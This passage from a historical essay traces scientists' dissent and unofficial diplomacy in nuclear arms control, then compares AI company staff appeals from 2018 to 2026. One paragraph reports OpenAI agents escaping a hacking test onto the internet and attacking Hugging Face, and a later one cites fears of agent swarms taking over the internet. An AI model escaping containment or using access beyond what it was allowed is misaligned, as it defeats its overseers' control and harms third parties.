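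Over the next decade Sakharov campaigned for political prisoners and won the Nobel Peace Prize. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan in an American newspaper, the government exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. The New York Sun's *What Andropov Knew* reports that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, believed he could charge Sakharov with treason but advised against it because a trial would give the West months to campaign. Sakharov remained in Gorky for almost seven years. He went on hunger strikes to obtain medical treatment abroad for his wife, and the authorities force-fed him during them.

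### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

The majority of Oppenheimer's committee hoped that American restraint would set an example. They did not know that Tamm's group had been working on the hydrogen bomb since 1948. The Soviet Union also had an early American design, probably from Fuchs, and by the end of 1949 it had Sakharov's layered design and a practical fusion fuel proposed by his colleague Vitaly Ginzburg. To follow the American example, Stalin would have had to stop a promising project. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead either way.

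The best evidence that Truman's decision influenced Stalin's is the timing. The Soviet government ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, and in March it sent Tamm and Sakharov to Arzamas-16. Truman may well have hastened the order. But the Soviet project had just finished its first atomic bomb and had people to spare, so the order would probably have come before long anyway.

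Restraint by example would therefore probably have failed. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed is harder to dismiss, because the United States could have offered it and continued research while watching for a Soviet test. If it had waited until August 1953, when Sakharov's design exploded with a yield of about 400 kilotons, it would not have been defenceless, because it had already tested a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons. The Americans might also have caught up by November 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a design with no limit on its yield, since they had needed less than two years to go from Teller and Ulam's idea to their own first test in November 1952.

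Teller could reply that nobody knew in 1950 how quickly either side would solve the problem, and that a two-year Soviet lead might have tempted Stalin. That was a risk, although the United States had more than a thousand atomic bombs by 1953 and Stalin was cautious about fighting it directly. In 1952 Vannevar Bush argued that the United States should postpone its first test and seek an agreement to ban such tests, but the government went ahead. Stalin would perhaps have rejected or broken the agreement, but the Americans never found out, although asking him would have done them little harm.

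### What dissent cost

Many insiders believe they can influence a government only while they go along with it. The Soviet cases partly support this. Kozhevnikov compares Vavilov, who praised every official policy and protected a few people in private, with Sakharov, who criticised the system openly and lost his position. He places Kapitsa between them. Kapitsa kept his influence for years by complaining only about science and industry, and lost it when he challenged Beria for power.

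Sakharov objected to tests for about ten years before 1968 and kept his honours and his access. Soviet leaders tolerated his disagreement as long as it was private and about weapons. He kept his access so that he could influence them, but they rarely acted on his objections. They published his figures when they were already suspending tests and took his advice on the test ban when they wanted an agreement, but ignored him in 1961, 1962 and 1967.

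Conforming did not protect Oppenheimer either. He accepted Truman's decision, stayed on the committee until 1952, and supported the hydrogen bomb once Teller and Ulam had made it practical. His enemies still used his earlier opposition against him. Rabi and Bethe had expressed similar views and kept their influence, so opposing the bomb was not enough on its own to ruin an American adviser. Oppenheimer also had a communist past, lies on record and an enemy in charge of the Commission.

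The penalties were far harsher in the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer lost his clearance and was publicly humiliated, but he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and in 1963 President Johnson gave him a government prize. Bethe could publish his objections and later change his mind, while Sakharov could not publish at home and lost his freedom for talking to foreign reporters. Sakharov's fame and medals still gave him some protection, whereas the authorities sent less famous dissidents to prison camps. Less prominent scientists in the United States also lost jobs and passports in the loyalty investigations of the 1950s, and had far fewer people to defend them.

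Sakharov may have had his greatest influence on arms policy after losing all official standing. Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986. At a scientists' forum there two months later, Sakharov urged the Soviet Union to stop making nuclear missile cuts conditional on limits to President Reagan's missile defence programme, which he thought would never work. Two weeks after that, Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the other arms control issues, and a treaty to eliminate them followed within the year. Von Hippel, who took part in the forum, notes that Gorbachev's advisers were pressing for the same change. As in 1963, Sakharov gave advice that a leader was almost ready to take, but this time he could give it in public.

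## The Pugwash conferences and scientists' part in arms control

Oppenheimer and Sakharov argued mostly with their own governments. From 1957 other scientists also talked regularly to colleagues from the rival bloc, in private and without official standing. Such talks are called unofficial or track-two diplomacy. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which grew out of a public appeal by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

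### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test came down on a Japanese fishing boat. The whole crew fell ill and one man died. The historian John Krige, reviewing in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*, traces the growth of the public movement against nuclear weapons to this accident. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, was by then studying radiation in London and tried to convince the British public that fallout was more dangerous than officials admitted.

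Russell presented the manifesto to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Einstein had signed it in April, a few days before he died. In Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the signers wrote that they were speaking "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed" but as human beings whose survival as a species was in doubt. They called on scientists to hold a conference on the danger. Their closing resolution urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully.

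The resolution did not ask any government to give up its bombs. The signers favoured an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as part of a general reduction of arms, but they expected countries at war to break it and build the weapons again. They thought the only real solution was to end war.

Physics Today's *Russell–Einstein manifesto* (2015) lists nine signers besides Russell and Einstein: Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa. Russell wanted people of opposed politics to sign the same text. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes political balance as his most perplexing problem with both the manifesto and the conference that followed. Joliot-Curie was a Communist and a leader of the Soviet-backed World Peace Council. Muller had worked in the Soviet Union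 in the 1930s and left disillusioned. Infeld lived in Warsaw, but no Soviet scientist signed. Russell had therefore achieved a much better balance of political opinions than of countries.

### The first conference and its rules

Russell, Rotblat and Powell took two years to arrange the conference. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for a five-day meeting in July 1957 at his estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. According to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*, 22 scientists came: seven from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. The Americans included Szilard and Rabinowitch, who had both served on Franck's committee.

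The participants divided into three committees, on the hazards of atomic energy in peace and war, the control of nuclear weapons, and the social responsibility of scientists. In their joint statement, which Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting* reproduces, they conceded that people with such different politics could not easily agree on controversial matters, but they thought the discussion had shown where they differed. Szilard especially valued the informal conversations. In an account he drafted that August, printed as *Leo Szilard* (1987), he described how a man could listen and answer with "a frown or a smile" without having to speak.

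The organisers required participants to meet in private and speak for themselves, not for a government or an institution. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an account on the Nobel Prize website, claims that this allowed a candour seldom found in official negotiations, and that ideas reached policy-makers quickly because many participants advised their governments. These claims are in tension, because a government's trusted adviser is rarely free to say whatever he thinks. Pugwash also had national groups from 1958, and by 1967 there were 22.

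### How private talks could change policy

Scientists at a private meeting can suggest things that diplomats cannot, because no government has to defend or withdraw the suggestion. If the other side's scientists are interested, both groups can tell the officials they know at home. The meetings can also have a slower effect, when advisers who hear an argument several times begin to use it themselves.

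Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, told his superiors in a September 1972 report that the meetings mattered because people who knew the problems well could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible for them (quoted in Evangelista 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*).

Evangelista points out that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete for attention with many other groups. A Soviet physicist who changed his mind at a conference therefore had a better chance of changing policy than his American colleague did, as long as the leaders wanted to hear from him.

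### Sealed stations and the test ban of 1963

By 1962 the main obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests was that a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake from far away. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would spy. The talks on international control had run into the same difficulty in 1946.

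At the tenth Pugwash conference, held in London from 3 to 7 September 1962, participants discussed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1962) reports that three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement proposing a large network of them. An international authority would periodically collect the sealed instruments to check them and read the records. With better data, the authority would recognise more tremors as earthquakes and need to request "very few on-site inspections".

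Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea within weeks. On 28 September he told the American president that he had considered the suggestion the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney made at "the recent Pugwash conference" (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). He said he would accept two or three stations on Soviet territory. American and Soviet scientists had approved the idea, he wrote, so "it appears that the scientists are already in agreement". The two leaders then exchanged offers through the Cuban missile crisis in October.

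| Date | Writer | Stations in the Soviet Union | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1962 | Khrushchev | Two or three | None |
| 8 October | Kennedy | Many more than two or three | "A modest number" |
| 19 December | Khrushchev | Three | Two or three |
| 28 December | Kennedy | Several, in the areas with most earthquakes | Eight to ten |
| 7 January 1963 | Khrushchev | Three, two of them moved to suit Kennedy | Two or three |

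In his October *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the Pugwash suggestions interesting but said he interpreted them differently. By December he was more dismissive. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) pointed out that the American scientists who signed the statement had spoken as individuals, had not consulted responsible officials, and included no seismologists. He said their agreement meant only that the idea deserved more study. He also objected that the three places Khrushchev had chosen lay outside the most active earthquake zones, where the stations would have been most useful for ruling out natural tremors.

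Khrushchev had treated a statement by six private people as if it were nearly an agreement between governments. He may have done this to put pressure on Kennedy, but such misunderstandings were a real danger of unofficial talks. Kennedy was also unsure who had come up with the idea of unmanned stations. Khrushchev credited two Britons, while Kennedy's officials had told him it was a Soviet proposal that some Americans had discussed. The FAS newsletter noted that the United States had earlier suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed ones.

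Official talks made things no clearer. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept between two and four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the two sides met ten times in January 1963 to discuss inspections and automatic stations, but they did not agree.

Although only five inspections separated the Soviet figure of three from the American figure of eight, the two governments had arrived at their numbers in different ways. The Americans started from the number of tremors they could not identify, so better instruments could bring their number down. Early in 1963, FAS cited press reports that the Americans might go below eight if the rest of the system was foolproof. According to Dean's account in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February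 25*, the Soviet negotiator Vasily Kuznetsov denied that the number of inspections had any scientific basis. Khrushchev thought inspections unnecessary and offered a few as a political concession, so better seismology gave him no reason to offer more.

The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty required neither stations nor inspectors. The sealed stations had helped to narrow the disagreement over underground tests, but the treaty did not ban those. Pugwash may have contributed more to the treaty by drawing attention to fallout. Krige suggests looking there first, since even the State Department's short history of the treaty links its origins to public concern about fallout. But newspapers, protest movements and the Japanese fishermen also helped to create that concern,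 and nobody can say how much of it was due to Pugwash.

### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

At a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued, as Sakharov later did, that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race. The Soviet participants found this odd, because they thought such defences protected people and saw no reason to ban them.

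The argument continued in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, a smaller offshoot of Pugwash. The argument depended on the view, by then common among American strategists, that mutually assured destruction kept the peace. Evangelista and colleagues note that Soviet participants did not accept this view at first, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them.

Three years of talks had not persuaded the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. He said publicly in London in February 1967 that defensive systems were not a cause of the arms race. That June he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, explained the case against missile defence. Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. Sakharov wrote his secret letter against missile defence the following month. A year after Glassboro the Soviet government agreed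 to negotiate, and in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites.

*Arms control physics*, in Physics Today, presents the change in the Soviet position as a contribution to the treaty. The cause of that change is less clear, because Soviet leaders had a simpler reason to reconsider than anything they could have learned at Pugwash. Until September 1967 the Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow while the United States had not decided to deploy one, so an agreement would have restricted mainly the Soviet side. After McNamara announced an American system that month, a treaty would also stop a rival programme with better technology and more money.

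*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what the ABM treaty contained separately from whether there would have been a treaty at all. Its author argues in a reply to a reader that the unofficial talks, if they had any effect, were needed for the Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits with some enthusiasm. But the author doubts that the talks were needed for the final result, since ordinary bargaining might have led the Soviets to the same limits.

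Cost and fear of an American system seem to have given Moscow a reason to negotiate, and the scientists seem to have explained to its advisers why very low limits could make both sides safer. The political scientist Bernd Kubbig studied the same talks in *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996). Kubbig (1998) calls the scientists icebreakers who kept a conversation going even during the Vietnam War, but he also finds evidence in the sources of the conferences' limits.

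### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, ran the seismic monitoring of 1986, which Pugwash did not organise. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is an insiders' account of the project. Many participants knew each other from a related network that had formed around the FAS and a new committee of Soviet scientists in the early 1980s.

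Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, but President Reagan did not join him. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Bohr's birth, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council proposed joint monitoring stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the American one in Nevada. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed. He had become a close adviser to Gorbachev, which helps to explain the quick approval.

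The Americans arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and began setting up three stations. They had chosen instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because higher frequencies made it easier to tell an explosion from an earthquake. In a Norwegian recording from 14 September 1979, a distant earthquake dominates the trace between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a Soviet test of only half a kiloton stands out clearly between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. The permanent instruments sat in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and the scientists set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the rock carried vibrations. Soviet seismologists came to Nevada two years later.

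The stations were valuable mainly because they proved that the Soviet government would now let foreigners operate instruments near one of its most secret sites. In 1963 it had refused to allow more than three brief inspections a year. The stations detected no cheating, and in their first months there was no Soviet explosion nearby to record, because Gorbachev had suspended testing until the end of 1986.

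Von Hippel and colleagues credit the Kazakhstan stations with a "dramatic impact" on the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to stop tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The vote's timing supports them. The Senate took another six years to agree, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992. The Cold War had ended by the time the Senate agreed, and that surely mattered more to the law than the stations did. Governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It is still not in force, but von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

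Velikhov later arranged other visits. In 1987 he took three members of Congress to a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that the US government said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors judged that it was designed for early warning and could not have directed a missile defence, but its location still broke the treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted two years later. In July 1989 Soviet and American physicists tested radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear-armed missile. A detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead's neutrons from as far as 70 metres away, although American negotiators had argued that nobody could distinguish nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspections.

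### The evidence of influence

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that such networks changed Soviet policy. His *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses the archives of the Soviet Academy, the Communist Party and the foreign ministry to trace the activists' arguments through debates on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces. A reviewer in Physics Today found the argument powerful and praised his detailed account of how Khrushchev came to accept the test ban. Many other observers think that the scientists had negligible influence and that Reagan's policies ended the Cold War.

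Evangelista's best-known document is a 1972 report in which Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements: the ABM Treaty, the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first limits on offensive missiles, and the treaties on biological weapons and the seabed. The claim calls for caution because, as Evangelista explains, Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support for his group, and few people in that position would report that the meetings had achieved little. The report does show that a senior Soviet scientist thought his superiors would find the claim believable.

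The evidence is also limited. Evangelista told an interviewer in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994). The historian Paul Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) adds that the organisation is hard to study because it was complicated and its conferences were private. Privacy allowed participants to speak freely but also makes it hard to show what their discussions accomplished.

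Evangelista accepts that the governments might have wanted restraint even without the scientists' influence, for reasons including rough equality in weapons, the cost of the arms race, and Soviet memories of the Second World War. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), he argues that the disarmament network had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989 its members could campaign more freely but got less done, because power in Moscow was no longer so concentrated. If Soviet interests alone had decided these questions, how the government was organised should not have affected the scientists' success so much. But the country was also falling apart after 1989, and almost everyone there found it harder to get a policy carried out.

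One later example is easier to trace. In October 1991, at a workshop in Washington that Cochran and von Hippel had helped to organise, the American physicist Thomas Neff approached Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister. He suggested diluting the uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as reactor fuel. The two countries later agreed to do this with 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads. Over two decades, this uranium provided about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. This account comes from participants, but the idea, the person who proposed it and the official who received it are all known. Neff's proposal was also unusually good, because it offered a bankrupt government money.

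These cases suggest that unofficial talks worked best when a government already wanted to move and lacked a method. Khrushchev wanted a test ban without spies, and the sealed stations gave him something to offer. The seismologists gave Gorbachev a way to prove that his moratorium was genuine, which he already wanted to do. The talks did much less to change what a leader wanted, as Kosygin's reaction in 1967 shows.

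### Front, back channel or club

Critics in the United States called Pugwash a communist front. The staff of a Senate subcommittee on internal security investigated it in 1961, and the *Wall Street Journal* was still attacking it when Pugwash won the Nobel Prize. The suspicion had some basis, since Joliot-Curie had helped with the early planning and Eaton was outspokenly friendly towards the Soviet Union. In September 1960, after one of Eaton's interviews, three American members of the organising committee felt they had to explain his relationship to the conferences in a letter to the *Washington Post*, which FAS reprinted.

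But a front would not have worked so hard to convince Soviet scientists of an American theory of deterrence, and some Soviet hardliners accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism. American officials also grew more interested as they saw how useful the meetings could be, and at times the American delegation kept in close contact with the White House. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, so it evidently thought the talks could have consequences.

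The more serious criticism is that the communist delegates could not speak for themselves. Soviet authorities decided who could attend and also controlled the East European delegations. Gordon Barrett, whose research Evangelista and colleagues discuss, found that the Chinese Communist Party chose delegates for their political reliability, told them what to say and questioned them afterwards. He thinks China used the conferences to hide its nuclear ambitions. China stopped attending in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test. The Czechoslovak group begged the organisers not to discuss the Soviet invasion of their country at a 1969 meeting. The organisers refused, and the group's participation ended.

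Krige replies that Western participants were hardly independent either. The West German chancellor relied on Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker to represent his country's interests, and Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser, expressed views that were current in Washington. Krige has a fair point about influence, but he makes the two sides sound too similar. Wiesner could have criticised his government and kept his freedom, as Bethe did, while a Soviet delegate who criticised his own would probably never have travelled again.

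Vetting did less harm to the talks than one might expect, because a Soviet physicist whom the Party trusted could carry an argument back to people in power, even if he was a poor guide to what Soviet scientists privately believed. For practical arms control, that was more useful than hearing honest views from someone without such access. But vetted participants could not really speak as "human beings" without a nation, which the manifesto had promised they would.

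Japanese participants complained that Pugwash had also given up the manifesto's purpose. By the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates were taking deterrence for granted and discussing how to make it safer. According to Akira Kurosaki, some Japanese members regarded relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war as almost a betrayal of the manifesto. Krige describes how Pugwash changed from a left-wing group of dissenters into a respectable one that attracted people like Henry Kissinger. At Karlovy Vary in 1964, the main subjects were Germany's borders, a non-aggression treaty and nuclear arms in central Europe, and the first two required little scientific knowledge.

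The ABM Treaty shows how far Pugwash had moved. The treaty's supporters wanted each country's cities to remain vulnerable so that neither government would dare to attack. The manifesto's signatories would have found this a strange thing to celebrate, and the arsenals kept growing for years afterwards. Participants who accepted deterrence could answer that neither superpower was going to disarm and that abolitionists had won no comparable agreement, which is probably true of the 1960s. But people who advise governments for long enough tend to stop proposing what those governments will not accept. The Japanese scientists, who had less influence to lose, kept reminding the others of this.

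*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) treats these ties to governments as part of what made Pugwash a political actor at all. This seems a better approach than asking whether Pugwash was independent.

### The Nobel Peace Prize

In October 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, the Norwegian Nobel Committee divided the Peace Prize equally between Rotblat and Pugwash. The Committee's *Press release* (1995) cited their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics and "in the longer run, to eliminate such arms". It also credited Pugwash with bringing scientists and decision-makers together across political divides to work on proposals to reduce the nuclear threat.

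The committee named no treaty and did not try to judge how much difference the conferences had made. In the *Award ceremony speech* that December, its chairman, Francis Sejersted, associated Alfred Nobel's idea of peace with disarmament and fraternity, and contrasted it with peace based on fear, deterrence or a balance of power. This idea of peace was much closer to the 1955 manifesto and the Japanese critics than to the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty.

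## Appeals by AI company staff, 2018–2026

The physicists who built nuclear weapons mostly worked for governments, so anyone who objected had to persuade officials or leave. Most people who build the most capable AI models work for private companies. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. These frontier AI companies sell their models to businesses, the public and governments, and their investors expect them to grow quickly. Since 2018 their staff have signed several appeals, at first to their employers about military uses of AI. The largest, in July 2026, was addressed to the US government and concerned the speed of the whole industry.

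AI researchers can resign without asking permission, and rival companies are eager to hire them. Speaking openly is harder because they sign confidentiality agreements and receive much of their pay as shares that they earn over several years. Until May 2024 OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they already owned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to punish people who raised concerns about risk. Since January 2026 a California law has protected some staff of frontier companies who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

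### Military work

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, stating that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

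Google's staff got most of what they wanted, but only for a time. Other companies continued the work on Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused a Defense Department demand for the right to use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the department but insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human oversight. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Hundreds of employees at Google and dozens at OpenAI signed a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. OpenAI nevertheless reached an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order and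 said that it contained similar limits.

The Google staff of 2018 had objected to all work on weapons, whereas Anthropic was willing to help the American military and was arguing about limits. Its limit on surveillance protected only people in the United States, so it had little to do with giving people of all nations equal weight. The limit on weapons would have protected foreigners too, though Anthropic's main argument was that current models were not reliable enough for the task.

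### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of fewer than 200 words. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, their abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" the world would need if it wanted to control the speed of automated AI research.

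They did not describe these tools. A technical tool might measure how fast a company's models are improving, and a governance tool might be a treaty or a regulator with the power to act on the measurement. They did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet, propose a danger level at which slowing should start, or name who would decide. They made no demands of their employers and did not threaten any action if the government refused. Some reporters mistakenly described the appeal as a call for a slowdown, as in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

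In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the AI commentator thezvi thought the letter drew wide support because its wording was modest. People who wanted to prepare could sign even if they thought it too early to act. The organisers also avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers. He strongly supported the request but would have been more explicit about the risk of human extinction.

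Two weeks earlier, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The agents got onto the internet and concluded that Hugging Face might have the solutions. The incident made the letter's warning about control much easier to believe, although the signatories did not mention it in their statement.

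### Who signed

The list had 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir copied it on the first evening in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August.

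Almost half the people on the first evening's list worked for Anthropic, and only 18 worked outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. thezvi reproduces a slightly later count that compares the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

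These percentages are rough. The figure of 10,219 is far too small for the whole of Google, but some signatories worked in parts of the company it leaves out. The count also includes salespeople and recruiters along with researchers. Still, at least nine in ten employees at each of the three companies did not sign. This doesn't show that they disagreed with the letter, since some may never have seen it.

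Support was much stronger at the top. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and four of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Fortune (2026) called the statement striking because these companies normally compete fiercely. But the senior signatures also made it less of a protest, since it takes little courage for an Anthropic engineer to agree publicly with the chief executive.

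Anthropic and OpenAI both responded warmly. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes Anthropic as saying its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded, saying only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

The signatories wanted an international effort but addressed only the US government. This was sensible, because nearly all of them worked for American companies, which that government could regulate. But the United States was also a competitor in the race they wanted to slow, and other countries might reasonably distrust tools it had helped design. The statement favours no country. It does not mention China or an American lead, and it describes competitive pressure as affecting every country.

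### Disagreements among the signatories

By the first evening, 70 people had added personal comments. They disagreed widely about how soon the tools would be needed. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called pacing a "potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, but did not want governments to have to invent it during a crisis.

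They also disagreed about the role of government. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped companies would voluntarily begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed despite being "deeply wary" of how any government might use such powerful technology. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, warned that many plans for a slowdown would leave AI in the hands of a few people.

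National loyalty also divided them. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should "maintain its edge in AI" and avoid slowing down while its competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to cooperate with China on safety, pointing out that China had shown interest. An anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an effort not tied to any country. Christian Ryan, a foreign national at Anthropic, thought American support was essential to "the liberties of the free world".

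All of these people could support research into pacing, but they would probably have disagreed about any actual limit, because Moore would want to know what China had agreed to and Clyde might think there was no time to wait for an answer. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders were worried about the speed of AI, but weak evidence that they would support any particular way of slowing it.

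### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter he had signed and said companies should slow the improvement of their models, not just prepare to. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him fear that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

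Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety rules. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this.
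3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify it.

He did not want to stop training new models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research with current models could greatly reduce the danger.

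Other chief executives replied quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose chief scientist had signed the July letter, suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He said that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, apparently to show that each company could manage the safety of its own models.

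Companies that want to slow down together also have a legal problem. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that American competition law could treat such a deal as an agreement between rivals to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Each company could admit evaluators on its own without breaking the law, but a shared limit on the pace of development might require action by Congress.

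### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States must keep its lead over China (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The Chinese reaction was also hostile.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December to set dates for implementing it. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for a board committee at each company to review compliance by that January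 date.

These measures resemble Amodei's first step, although an auditor the company hires may see less than an evaluator who works there every day. None of the published milestones limits the speed of development or requires the international effort that the July signatories requested. Trump accepted checks on the companies as long as the checks did not slow them down.

### The six-week delay

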